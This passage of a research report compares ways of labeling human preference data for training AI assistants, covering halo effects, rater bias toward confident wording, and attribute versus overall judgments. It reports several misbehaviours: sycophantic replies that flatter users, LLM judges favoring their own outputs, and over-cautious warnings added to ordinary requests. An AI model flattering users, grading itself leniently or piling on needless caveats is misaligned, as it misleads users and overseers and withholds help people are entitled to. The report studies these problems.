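Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality, and in the two experiments that report a figure, they were 13% more likely to say they would return to the model. But they were 10% to 28% less willing than the other group to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. In letters to the other person in the imagined conflicts, about 75% of participants who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

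A developer who saw only the quality ratings would conclude that the sycophantic model was better. An attribute form filled in by the same participants might not help much, because many of them described the sycophantic replies as "objective" or "fair". The harm became visible because the researchers measured what participants intended to do next, which neither label format does. (In the live chats, less willingness to apologize isn't necessarily bad, since some participants may have been right about their own conflicts. The two experiments with imagined conflicts don't have this problem.)

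The critical replies in these experiments passed moral judgment on the user, but someone who asks whether they were in the wrong has asked for that judgment. The criticism therefore isn't preachy in the sense used here, and the experiments aren't evidence that people dislike preachiness. A developer training a model can't tell from a low score alone whether the rater was reacting to a lecture or to fair criticism. If the developer pools many kinds of request, dislike of both will push the model toward telling people that they did nothing wrong. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025 because it was too flattering.

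Making the replies sound warmer and more human had no significant effect on quality ratings in the one experiment that tested it. This doesn't contradict the results on receptive wording, because participants saw one reply each rather than two side by side, and sounding human isn't the same as acknowledging someone's point of view. An effect as small as 0.13 points would also have been hard to detect.

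Existing attribute labels for sycophancy don't separate it from courtesy, because common measures count validation, indirectness and positivity as signs of sycophancy. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* rewrote human comments to be more receptive, and their scores on these measures rose sharply, even though about 98% of the rewritten comments still gave the same verdict. A developer who penalized high scores would train the model to be curt when it disagrees with someone.

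The same researchers used a better test that measures changes in the verdict rather than tone. They gave each model the same conflict twice, once in the user's own words and once in a neutral third-person account. A score of 0.5 means the model is no more lenient when the user tells the story. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash all scored between 0.47 and 0.50, so their verdicts didn't favor the user.

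The test also showed that a developer can improve tone without changing the verdict. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 5 to be more receptive, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.56. When it wrote its answer and then revised the wording, the score was 0.48.

### Preachiness is missing from the measurements

Few studies directly measure preachiness or condescension in preference data. None of the studies described here labeled either fault in pairs of replies for which raters also gave an overall preference.

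*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) comes fairly close to answering this question. It used a language model to compare the replies in existing preference datasets on 40 traits, such as politeness, confidence and agreeing with the user. Neither preachiness nor condescension is on the list. The nearest traits are "has a more avoidant tone", "refuses to answer the question" and "includes more ethical considerations", but a reply can discuss ethics without preaching, especially if the user asked about them.

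The researchers combine how often a trait differs with how raters respond to it. If *r* is the share of pairs in which one reply has more of the trait, and *a* is the share of those pairs in which raters chose that reply, then:

$$\text{strength} = (2a - 1) \times r$$

In 10,000 conversations from LMArena, an avoidant tone had a strength of −0.07 and refusing had a strength of −0.05, where negative values mean a trait was discouraged. Including more ethical considerations wasn't among the five most discouraged traits, the weakest of which had a strength of −0.03.

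These small numbers don't show that raters barely care. A strength of −0.07 could mean that the replies differ in 7% of pairs and the avoidant one always loses, or that they differ in every pair and the avoidant one wins 46.5% of the time. Both cases give about equally weak training signals on average, but a user who meets an avoidant reply would experience them very differently.

The trait "is more offensive" applied to only 70 of the 10,000 pairs. Raters chose the more offensive reply in about 87% of those pairs, yet the trait's strength was only 0.005. Perhaps the less offensive reply was often a refusal. Seventy pairs are enough to show which reply raters tended to choose, but probably too few to work out why.

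If the preference were milder, 70 pairs usually wouldn't be enough to show its direction. Suppose the more condescending reply loses 60% of the time when the replies are otherwise equal, which corresponds to a weight of about −0.4. With 70 such pairs, the estimated weight would have a standard error of about 0.24, so its 95% confidence interval would usually include zero. Formatting differed in 7,082 of the 10,000 pairs, and the standard error for a trait that common would be about 0.02.

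As with PRISM and Community Alignment, how often replies differ depends on which models write them. If two refusals both come from Claude Opus 4.6, each has a 92% chance of giving ethical grounds. Treating the replies as independent, only about 15% of pairs would contain one refusal that gives ethical grounds and one that doesn't:

$$2 \times 0.92 \times 0.08 \approx 0.15$$

The real share is probably lower, because one model's replies to the same request tend to be similar. If one refusal comes from Claude Opus 4.6 and the other from GPT-4o, at least 85% of pairs (0.92 × 0.92) would contain one refusal that cites ethical grounds and one that gives no reason. A developer who takes both replies from its own latest model, which is convenient in training, could therefore collect many preferences and learn almost nothing about moralizing.

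Mixing models also causes problems because Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-4o differ in much more than how they refuse. Rewriting replies is a better way to isolate one fault. A developer could take accurate replies, add a lecture to a copy of each, check that nothing else has changed, and ask raters which version they prefer. If the weight raters give to the lecture is small, a thousand such pairs would estimate it to within about 0.12. The developer would still need to label preachiness in a sample of its ordinary training pairs, because the experiment would measure how much raters mind a lecture but not how often those pairs let them choose a reply without one.

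## Can raters judge one attribute apart from the rest?

A preachiness label is useful only if raters base it on preachiness. Annoyance at a wrong date, for example, might lead a rater to mark a reply as preachy too. This is a halo effect, and it would cause the developer to penalize the wrong fault. Vanhove (2011), in *Rating Accuracy and Cognitive Load Associated with the Distributional Assessment Model*, gives the example of a waiter whose customers overlook mixed-up drink orders and wrong change because he is polite, handsome and funny.

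Scores for different attributes can rise and fall together without a halo effect. Replies that lecture often also talk down to the user, so a rater who gives high scores for both faults may be right. To detect a halo effect, researchers need to know the correct scores, or change one quality of a reply and see whether ratings of the others change.

### What a halo does to a total score

One argument for attribute scores is that errors partly cancel when a developer adds several ratings together. Cho (1992), in *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation*, found mathematically that the error in the total usually shrinks as the number of attributes grows, though by less with each added attribute.

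A halo weakens this effect because it pushes all the ratings the same way. In the simplest case, the total is the average of n ratings, each rating has an error with standard deviation s, and the errors in any two ratings have correlation ρ. The standard deviation of the error in the total is then:

$$s\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\rho}{n}}$$

If the error in each attribute rating has a standard deviation of s, the error in the average of five ratings has a standard deviation of 0.45s when the errors are unrelated. If a halo effect raises the correlation between the errors to 0.5, this becomes 0.77s, and even averaging twenty attributes would only reduce it to 0.72s.

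A halo can also be large compared with the real differences between replies. With the weights used earlier for the grounded teenager, the sympathetic reply scored 2.6 and the lecturing reply 1.2, a difference of 1.4 points. If a rater's general dislike of a reply makes them rate it one point worse on every row, which means one point higher on the rows for faults, its total falls by a full point.

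According to Cho, Armstrong argued in 1985 that splitting an estimate into parts improves it when the parts are relatively independent, about equally important, and based on valid and reliable information. Ratings of tone probably often fail the independence condition.

### Marking errors in 900 replies

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested how well crowdworkers could judge errors one at a time. They collected 900 texts by four language models and human writers, written in response to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of raters marked whether each text contained each of ten errors: harmful content, bad grammar or spelling, overstepping a chatbot's role, repetition, refusing a reasonable request, wrong formatting, irrelevance, factual mistakes, misrepresenting the request, and self-contradiction.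 A separate group, who did not see the error list, scored overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual mistakes and misrepresenting the request had much smaller weights, and four errors had zero weight, probably because they appeared in less than 1% of the texts.

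Hosking and colleagues conclude that overall scores under-represent factual errors. That is likely, but the regression can't show how much of the small weight on these errors comes from raters who didn't care about them or didn't notice them. The weight may also be small because the first group often mislabeled factual errors, which would make the regression underestimate the errors' effect even on scores from raters who cared a lot about them.

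There is some reason to suspect this, because raters agreed less about factual mistakes than about any other error. The researchers measured agreement with AC1, a statistic that adjusts for chance agreement and equals 1 when raters always agree. AC1 ranged from 0.64 for factual mistakes to 0.94 for refusals.

The figure for refusals is less impressive than it looks. If *q* is the share of yes answers and *P* is the share of cases in which two raters agree, then:

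$$AC1 = \frac{P - 2q(1-q)}{1 - 2q(1-q)}$$

Only about 2% of the texts were refusals. Two raters who each labeled a random 2% of the texts as refusals would agree on 96% of the texts, and their AC1 would also be about 0.96. One group's refusal labels predicted the other group's overall scores, which is better evidence that raters could recognize refusals.

#### Replies to the wrong prompt

The researchers also showed raters some replies paired with the wrong prompt. Raters scored these replies below the matched ones over 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. They correctly marked the mismatched replies as less relevant, and they didn't report more repetition or refusals. But they also reported more factual mistakes and self-contradiction, neither of which should depend on the prompt.

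The instructions told raters to judge each error separately, and said that a correct but irrelevant reply should pass the checks for factuality and contradiction. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters still form a first impression and then expect a bad reply to contain more errors.

The result for self-contradiction is the clearer sign of a halo. A description of a waterproof jacket might reasonably seem false next to a prompt about a cotton one, but whether a text contradicts itself does not depend on the prompt. Ratings for repetition and refusal did not change, which suggests that a halo affects some attributes much more than others.

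### Confident wording hides mistakes

In another experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to vary the style of 1,500 replies. One instruction was to answer cautiously, as if the model didn't know the topic, and another was to be authoritative and persuasive. Two more were to use simple language and to use complex language. Different groups of crowdworkers rated overall quality, errors and style. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 of the replies themselves for each type of error.

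These are the shares of replies with factual mistakes, leaving out refusals:

| Hidden instruction | According to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers' ranking is the reverse of the researchers'. Crowdworkers thought the cautious replies were the least accurate, even though those replies tended to be shorter and so probably made fewer claims that could be wrong.

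The researchers' figures come from only about 50 to 60 replies per style, so their ranking could be partly luck. The researchers also knew what they were testing for. But the gap of 22 percentage points for authoritative replies is too large for these limitations to explain. Crowdworkers also missed repetition in those replies, reporting it in 1.2% while the researchers found it in 10.5%. Noticing repetition takes no outside knowledge, so the difficulty of checking facts can't be the whole explanation.

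Raters' bias toward assertive replies is a problem for both label formats. Overall quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness, so training on overall scores could reward confident wording (although raters may also perceive good replies as more assertive). A developer might add a separate accuracy score to check for this, but crowdworkers' accuracy scores have the same bias, so they would seem to confirm that the confident replies were better.

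The researchers found tentative signs of this bias in a finished model. At the same level of quality, raters judged Llama 2, which Meta trained with RLHF, to be more assertive than the other models. The models also differed in many other ways, so the training may not be the cause.

None of the ten errors covers preachiness or condescension, and over-caution counts only if it amounts to a refusal. When the researchers asked Llama 2 how to make sloe gin, it warned that doing so might be illegal and advised against trying without proper knowledge. A rater could have marked this as a refusal, but the form had no place to record needless warnings in a reply that also gave the recipe.

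The raters who checked for errors then gave an overall score, and their scores tracked almost every error more closely than the other group's did. Hosking and colleagues attribute this to priming, because the checklist made raters think about those errors. Part of the effect may also arise because a rater who wrongly believes that a reply contains a mistake will both mark the mistake and lower the overall score, while someone else's score won't reflect that belief. Either way, a developer who wants an independent overall preference should get it from people who haven't just filled in the attribute form.

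### What psychologists learned from rating jobs

Personnel psychologists were comparing "holistic" and "decomposed" judgments decades before anyone rated chatbots. In 1980, Cornelius and Lyness asked 115 people in several organizations to rate their own jobs on 13 scales, and to do it again some weeks later. Alpha Architect's *A comparison of holistic and decomposed judgment strategies in job analyses*, an investment blog's summary of the paper, gives these correlations, apparently between the two sessions:

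| Strategy | What the job holder does | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Holistic | Rates the whole job on each scale | 0.80 |
| Decomposed, with a formula | Rates each task, and a formula combines the ratings | 0.82 |
| Decomposed, then holistic | Rates each task, then rates the whole job | 0.60 |

Job holders agreed with each other more when the formula was used, but holistic ratings were just as consistent over time and matched the ratings of supervisors and job analysts equally well. Rating the parts and then the whole was the least effective strategy on every measure.

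That last result is a warning for projects like Nvidia's HelpSteer2, whose raters score each reply on overall helpfulness and four narrower attributes. It may not fully apply to them, because rating every task in a job on 13 scales is more tiring than scoring a chat reply on five. But it is another reason to have different people give the attribute scores and the overall preference.

Lyness and Cornelius published another comparison in 1982, and later researchers have drawn different conclusions from it. Cho lists it among studies in which splitting a judgment into parts made it more reliable and accurate. *Holistic versus Decomposed Rating Scales* (2003) cites both papers as evidence that holistic questions aren't necessarily more demanding for raters, depending on how researchers measure demand.

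The 2003 study tested this by having 303 students rate jobs using 17 broad items and 160 detailed ones, sometimes while remembering an eight-digit number. Distracted and undistracted ratings correlated at 0.66 for the detailed items and 0.74 for the broad ones, so distraction changed the detailed ratings more. But distracted raters agreed with one another least when they used the broad items. Splitting the question therefore seems to help people agree, but a long form makes each person's answers less stable.

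Accuracy is harder to study because someone has to establish the right answer. In *Distributional Ratings, Judgment Decomposition, and Their Impact on Interrater Agreement*, Jako and Murphy (1990) had people rate videotaped lectures at three levels of detail and found that more detailed questions improved both agreement and accuracy. *Call Me Old Fashioned*, a study of job ratings, found that decomposed ratings matched an outside analysis better than holistic ones did, but agreement between raters was inadequate with both.

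The two formats can also give quite different answers. In *Holistic versus decomposed ratings of general dimensions of work activity*, Gibson, Harvey and Harris (2007) compared two ways of rating 42 general work activities. A US government job database uses a single question for each activity, while the other method builds each score from many specific questions. The two sets of ratings matched poorly, and job holders tended to give higher ratings than professional analysts did.

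Most of these studies ask people to describe something, and the benefit of rating attributes separately may be smaller when people judge how much they like something. Cho had people evaluate six imaginary job offers twice, two weeks apart, using anything from one overall score to scores on twelve attributes. With more attributes, the scores for each job changed less between sessions. But the ranking of the jobs didn't become significantly more consistent, and a ranking is mostly what a developer needs when choosing between replies.

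In their study of job applicants, Arkes and colleagues found that separate ratings generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant characteristics than overall ratings did. Their participants preferred to give overall ratings, so a developer who wants careful attribute scores may have to pay raters for the extra effort.

### LLM judges are not free of halos

Developers could try to avoid human raters' halos by using LLM judges. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested twelve of them on 2,377 student essays. To measure halo, the study fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the skill, then examined the model's errors. If the essays a judge scores higher than predicted on grammar also tend to get higher scores than predicted on argument and organization, that suggests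 a halo.

An initial comparison suggested that the LLM judges' halos were at least as strong as those of trained human raters. Sunkavalli compared people and models on the same scoring forms and found no credible evidence that the models were worse. This is only modestly reassuring, because trained human raters have halos too.

Requesting each score in a separate call halved the halo effect. This is an easy fix for LLM judges, since a new call doesn't include the score the model just gave. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also relies mainly on judging one criterion at a time, citing research on halo effects in human ratings dating back to 1920.

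Judges can also differ greatly in harshness. Sunkavalli's judges correlated similarly with human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. Changing a judge's version moved scores by up to 13% of the scale. On a preachiness scale from 1 to 5, a shift that size would be about half a point, so a developer could easily mistake a change of judge for a change in the assistant.

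#### Judges go easy on their own replies

If a judge favors replies that it wrote itself, precise criteria might be expected to stop it. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with criteria that a computer program can check, such as "no commas" or whether code passes a test. They looked only at criteria that a reply had failed, and counted how often the judge wrongly passed it:

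$$\text{self-preference ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{average share for unrelated models' failures}}$$

A judge that passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of other models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. On coding problems, eight of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio was about 20, probably in part because it rarely passed other models' faulty code, which makes the denominator small. On simple writing instructions, the bias was much weaker and was statistically significant for only two judges.

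The researchers then used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people. Six judges favored their own replies, and four scored their own more harshly than other models' replies. GPT-5 inflated its own score by more than 4 points out of 100 relative to other models' scores. HealthBench has no objectively right answers, so the researchers compared each judge with the majority vote of five LLM judges, which wouldn't reveal a bias that all five shared.

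Self-preference was stronger for criteria about communication than for criteria about accuracy, and stronger for criteria that describe a fault than for those that describe a merit. This is a problem for measuring interaction quality, where a criterion such as "The reply lectures the user" describes a fault in communication.

Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was significantly worse when judges compared two replies than when they checked criteria, which is a reason to use attribute labels rather than pairwise preferences. But judging each criterion separately produced slightly more self-preference than judging them all together. A developer who uses separate calls to reduce halo should therefore choose a judge from a different model family than the assistant. A majority vote of several judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

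### How to get separate answers

Vanhove lists several methods that appear to reduce rater error: training raters, using more experienced ones, giving them fewer things to rate, and replacing general scales with checklists of behavior. Hosking and colleagues recommend precise instructions, several examples, and a trained group of raters.

Yes/no questions don't solve the problem by themselves. The crowdworkers in the Hosking study gave yes/no answers about both refusals and factual mistakes, and only their answers about mistakes changed when the prompt was wrong. It probably matters more whether raters can point to the answer in the text. For the three faults in interaction quality, such questions might look like this:

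| Fault | Question about the text | When a "yes" is misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Preachiness | Does the reply tell the user what is morally right? | The user asked whether they had behaved badly |
| Condescension | Does the reply define a term that the user has already used correctly? | The user asked for a definition to quote to someone else |
| Over-caution | Does the reply advise seeing a professional? | The user has described chest pain |

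Raters could probably answer these questions with less influence from the reply's other attributes than if they scored preachiness from 1 to 5. But the questions measure what the developer cares about less directly, as the last column shows. When labels are more observable, whoever combines them has to make more of the judgment about context.

Examples can help with the judgment that remains, and training should include some in which one fault occurs without the other. Two refusals that differ only in an added moral remark would show raters what preachiness looks like, and a rude reply with no moral content would show them that rudeness alone is not preachy. Simply telling raters to avoid similar scores could reduce the correlation between attributes without making any score more accurate.

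Agreement between raters isn't enough to show that training has worked, because raters who share the same halo bias can agree on wrong ratings. Vanhove tested a form on which raters estimate how often an employee performs at each level. People who used it agreed with one another more, but their ratings were barely more accurate, and they found the task more demanding.

For human raters, the closest equivalent of a separate call is to give each person only one attribute. One rater's bad mood or personal dislike then can't affect every row. But impressions that all the raters share, such as the trust that confident wording inspires, would remain. In the earlier formula, suppose that errors have a correlation of 0.5 when one person fills in the whole form, and that half of this comes from shared impressions. Using five raters lowers the correlation to 0.25 and the error in the total from 0.77s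 to 0.63s, still well above the 0.45s for unrelated errors. The developer also has to pay five people to read the same reply.

A direct test for a halo effect would therefore be worthwhile. A developer could make one fact wrong in a polite, accurate reply and ask new raters how preachy it is. If they score it as preachier than the original, they are recording something other than preachiness. The developer could also add a lecture to the original reply and check whether its accuracy score falls.

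Over-caution needs a different approach because raters can't judge it without considering the request. One person could read only the request and say whether it calls for a warning, while another reads the reply and says whether it contains one. The developer would count the reply as over-cautious if it contains a warning that the request didn't call for. The person judging the request would never see the reply, so their answer couldn't depend on how much they liked it.

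## What studies found when they compared the formats

To test decomposition alone, a study would change only the question raters answer. Two groups would judge the same replies in the same way, for instance by comparing pairs, but one group would say which reply is better and the other which is warmer, more accurate and less preachy. In the four-cell table, this means moving from the overall row to the attribute row within the same column. Researchers have rarely done this with AI replies. Some change only the column, from comparing replies to scoring each one separately. Others change both the row and the column, as Yang and colleagues did when they tested lawyers' overall choices against rubric scores.

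### Five scores or one

In 2024, Nvidia made the first comparison that used the same replies for both kinds of training data. For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues had three to five raters score each of two replies on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The same raters then had to choose the better reply, with no option to declare a tie, and say whether it was slightly better, better or much better.

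The researchers trained several reward models on these labels, all starting from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. They then tested the models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks that each require picking the better of two replies.

| Labels used in training | Cell of the table | RewardBench score |
|---|---|---|
| All five scores | Attribute, absolute | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness score only | Overall, absolute | 93.0 |
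| Choices, ignoring strength | Overall, pairwise | 91.5 |
| Choices, weighted by strength | Overall, pairwise | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores, then choices weighted by strength | Overall, both | 93.7 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the format "does not matter too much" as long as training uses everything the raters recorded. Ignoring the strength of preferences lowered results by 1.2 points, twice the difference between using one score and using five.

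The top two rows come closest to a test of decomposition, because both models learned from absolute scores by regression. The model with five scores did 0.6 points worse, which could easily be chance, since a score near 93 on this many tasks has a standard error of about half a point if every task counts equally. The same model scored higher, 85.5 to 84.2, in the category that tests whether models can tell a great reply from a good one.

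However, helpfulness, one of the five attributes, is itself an overall score of how good the reply is. The experiment therefore compared an overall score with the same score plus four narrower ones. No model learned from the narrower attributes alone, so the results can't show whether those attributes could replace an overall judgment.

Another problem is that the same raters provided both labels. The strength of their preferences correlated at 0.90 with the difference between their helpfulness scores. Both may measure the same thing, but people who have just given one reply a 4 and the other a 2 will also want their choice to be consistent. In addition, no attribute covered tone, so the four narrower scores were unlikely to help measure interaction quality.

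Combining the formats gave the best result, which suggests that scores and choices contain somewhat different information. But the gain depended on how the researchers used the choices. When they started from the helpfulness model and ignored the strength of preferences, the score fell from 93.0 to 92.7. A third method, which required a larger gap in scores for stronger preferences, left it at 93.0.

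### Does a choice find a difference or create one?

When two replies had the same helpfulness score, raters still showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that asking raters to choose between replies can reveal differences that a five-point scale misses. That would matter for tone, because two equally helpful replies may differ mainly in how they treat the user.

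The figure is less convincing once we consider how the researchers calculated it. They kept the three most similar choices for each pair, averaged them and rounded to the nearest whole number. Suppose two replies are equally good, and raters pick "slightly better" for one or the other at random:

| Raters per pair | Chance of a "consistent" preference |
|---|---|
| 3 | 25% |
| 4 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 100% |

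With five raters, at least three must pick the same side, so keeping the three most similar choices removes the disagreement. Since each pair had three to five raters, a rate of 45.5% is about what we might see if many of the ties were genuine. This figure alone can't show whether the preferences were random or real. Agreement on the raw choices was moderate, with a kappa of 0.49. It reached 0.88 only after the researchers kept the closest labels and dropped the pairs on which raters still disagreed.

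Asking people again is a better test. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same reply again 73.9% of the time when they had originally called it much better, and 58.6% of the time when they had called it slightly better. Participants could also answer "about the same", so random answers would have matched less than half the time. Slight preferences therefore seem to contain some information, though ten people are too few to say how much.

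The researchers then tested their models only on the "much better" pairs. This makes sense for a clean test, but it could remove most of the evidence about tone, because a mild lecture in an otherwise good reply probably makes it only slightly worse. Weighting preferences by strength has a similar effect, since a slight preference then counts a third as much as a strong one.

The strength of a preference seems to matter less when a developer only wants to rank models. *Command A* describes evaluations with 800 samples and about 65 raters each, in which counting strong and weak preferences separately did not change the ranking. Cohere kept the strength options because they made raters more confident in their answers.

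There is good evidence that LLM judges asked to compare two replies can prefer one even when they would score both the same. When two replies followed every instruction equally well, the judges in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* gave them identical scores in 85% to 93% of cases but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of comparisons.

Changing only the style of the lower-ranked reply reversed an AI judge's preference in about 35% of pairs when the judge compared the replies directly, and in 9% when it scored them separately. A developer who wants to penalize flattery might therefore do better with absolute scores, even when asking only one overall question. The judges were open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, much less capable than current models.

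### Nvidia dropped the attribute scores

Nvidia's next datasets moved away from fixed attributes. HelpSteer3-Preference is more than four times as large as its predecessor. Its instructions to raters still cover the five axes, but the labels Wang and colleagues describe are an overall preference, the strength of that preference, and a reason of 10 to 50 words.

A companion dataset replaced the attribute scores with written feedback. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had raters write 50 to 250 words on each reply, beginning with a grade from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". They argue that fixed dimensions may be too coarse. A low correctness score, for instance, doesn't show where the mistake is in a reply of several thousand words.

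Written feedback also lets raters report problems that the form leaves out, such as preachiness. But a rater might not mention a preachy reply, so a developer can't treat silence as a score of 1 for preachiness. To find out how often replies are preachy, the developer would still have to ask every rater.

The later datasets also cast doubt on the 2024 results. In 2025, Wang and colleagues wrote that RewardBench was no longer relevant for the best reward models. Top scores had passed 95%, and formatting sometimes revealed which reply was better. In many math tasks, for example, the better and worse replies marked their final answers differently.

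The advantage of combining formats disappeared on RM-Bench, a newer and harder test. Nvidia's released 2024 model, which learned from both helpfulness scores and choices, had scored 94.1 on RewardBench after some further adjustment. On RM-Bench it scored 70.7, while a model trained on the 2024 choices alone scored 77.3. The choices-only model started from a newer version of Llama, so this isn't a fair test of whether scores help. Still, the 2024 ranking isn't a reliable guide to choosing a label format.

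The choice of raters and prompts may matter more than the format. Nvidia used one vendor for the English data and another for the multilingual data. Both vendors' raters used the same scale, but the multilingual raters gave many more slight preferences. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the worse reply is longer or has more formatting, a reward model trained on the multilingual data scored 80.0 and one trained on the English data scored 71.1. The prompts also came from different sources, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to the raters.

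Written reasons have also become more useful. In 2024, a reward model that learned to write a justification before choosing scored 88.1 on RewardBench, compared with 90.0 for one that learned only to choose. In 2025, models that wrote a critique before scoring a reply reached 84.2 on RM-Bench, compared with 82.4 for the best ordinary reward models trained on the same dataset. However, the critique-writing models had a different starting model and training method, and they needed over 100 times as much computation to score a reply.

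*RLBFF* (2025) returned to attributes, this time as yes/no labels for named principles, and the principles can differ from one reply to the next. The researchers compared this approach with a Bradley-Terry model trained on preferences for the same prompts and replies, and with a model trained on yes/no labels for one fixed principle, helpfulness. The helpfulness-only model serves as a control, separating the effect of asking yes/no questions from the effect of having many principles, and the 2024 comparison had no equivalent.

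### Overall scores against overall choices

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected overall judgments in two formats. Raters scored single replies from 1 to 7 and separately compared pairs of replies, which they could call equal. The instructions for both tasks told them to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness and to use their own judgment. The researchers then converted the scores into choices by counting the higher-scored reply as the winner.

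The two formats gave different results for more than half of the pairs. Most of the conflicts involved a tie, though:

| | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same result in both formats | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format and a winner in the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues describe this as an inconsistency between formats, but ordinary disagreement between people could explain much of it. They also measured how often one person's choice matched the majority of three others, giving half credit when only one side called the replies equal. The result was 62.7%. Scoring the table above in the same way gives almost the same figure:

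$$40.6\% + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 45.0\% = 63.1\%$$

Scores seem to agree with choices about as well as two sets of choices agree with each other. The comparison is inexact because a majority vote of three people is more consistent than one person's judgment. To isolate the effect of the format, the researchers would have needed the same people to do each task twice.

It is also unclear whether the formats made raters care about different things. In one example, raters comparing two replies preferred the dense one and found the other dull, while raters scoring them marked the dense one down for not following the instructions. The paper's abstract describes the opposite pattern, in which raters gave dense replies higher scores but chose between replies based on accuracy. Either could happen, but a few examples can't establish a general rule.

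The format mattered more when the researchers evaluated finished systems. They trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its choices, and used each to pick the best of 64 replies to a prompt. People then judged the selected replies against those of an older OpenAI model. These are the gains in win rate over picking a reply at random, in percentage points:

| | People compared replies | People scored replies |
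|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on choices | +11.2 | +4.3 |
| Reward model trained on scores | +5.3 | +5.0 |

With 553 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the systems are effectively tied in the right-hand column. But a developer who evaluated them by comparing replies would have concluded that training on choices was clearly better. A fair test of attribute labels against overall preferences would therefore need more than one kind of evaluation, because having raters judge the finished assistants only by overall preference might favor the assistant trained on overall preferences.

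A more recent experiment suggests the opposite. In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked an LLM judge for an overall score from 0 to 9 in six ways. They used the scores to build pairs of better and worse replies, then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on each set. The average benchmark score was 43.45 when the judge had scored each reply alone and 41.47 when it had seen two replies together. Before this training, the model scored 34.03.

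Adding detailed guidelines for each task made the results worse. The judge that saw two replies, wrote explanations and followed general guidelines produced a model that scored 41.23. With task-specific guidelines, the score fell to 40.33. He et al. suggest that checklists restrict a judge too much.

The judge always gave one overall score, so the experiment shows that a list of criteria can distract from an overall judgment, not that separate scores for those criteria would work badly. The language model that wrote the guidelines may also have chosen poor criteria, as the models in RubricBench often did. The researchers tested the guidelines only on a judge that saw two replies at once, so we don't know whether the guidelines would have hurt a judge that scored one reply at a time.

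The same paper gives another reason not to put much weight on small differences in RewardBench scores. A reward model that scored 94.3 on that test produced an assistant that averaged 1.4 points lower than the one produced by an LLM judge that scored 84.0.

### Five ways to judge a conversation

The conversational studies from 2022 used chatbots that are now obsolete, but they covered more cells of the table. Smith and colleagues tested five ways of judging whether one chatbot was better than another. They expected the same BlenderBot model to win each time, and counted a method as more sensitive if it gave that model a higher win rate. These are the results for the overall question, which asked whom people would prefer to talk to:

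| Method | Longer or shorter replies | Larger or smaller model | With or without dialogue training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two replies at every turn | 74% | 49% | 93% |
| Compare two whole conversations | 77% | 56% | 70% |
| Compare two conversations that each bot had with itself | 82% | 55% | 66% |
| Judge each reply alone | 55% | 59% | 64% |
| Rate each whole conversation alone | 58% | 60% | 71% |

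No method was best in every case. Comparing replies at every turn worked well when one bot often failed to make sense, because people notice this immediately during a conversation. Judging one bot at a time worked better when the two bots were similar but differed in size.

The results for length show why a sensitive method isn't always a good one. The two bots were the same model, except that one had to write at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per reply. Smith and colleagues suggest that seeing the replies side by side made the difference in length more obvious. If people then chose the longer reply because it looked more thorough, the method was detecting length more than quality. The same problem could affect measurements of preachiness, since adding a lecture makes a reply longer.

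This study also comes close to the clean test of decomposition. For the pairwise methods, Smith and colleagues ran separate evaluations that asked which bot people preferred, which sounded more human and which was more interesting. Only the question changed. When people compared replies at every turn, the expected winner's share was nearly the same for preference and humanness:

| Question | Longer or shorter replies | Larger or smaller model | With or without dialogue training |
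|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 63% | 48% | 80% |
| Humanness | 63% | 51% | 81% |
| Interestingness | 68% | 49% | 71% |

(These figures count every turn equally. The earlier table ignores the first turn and gives each conversation to the bot that won more turns.)

People may have preferred whichever bot sounded more human, or they may have answered a question about humanness by picking the bot they liked, which would be a halo effect. If there was a halo effect, the developer would learn little more from asking about one attribute than from asking for an overall preference.

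Raters distinguished the qualities better when they saw all three questions together. Judging one bot at a time, they called 70% of the expected winner's replies engaging and 70% human, but only 44% interesting. Smith and colleagues suspect that seeing the questions side by side helped. This complicates the advice to give each rater a single attribute, because a rater who sees only a question about condescension may use it to record every complaint. A compromise would be to show raters definitions of all the attributes but ask them to label only one.

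### Yes/no labels on 400 conversations

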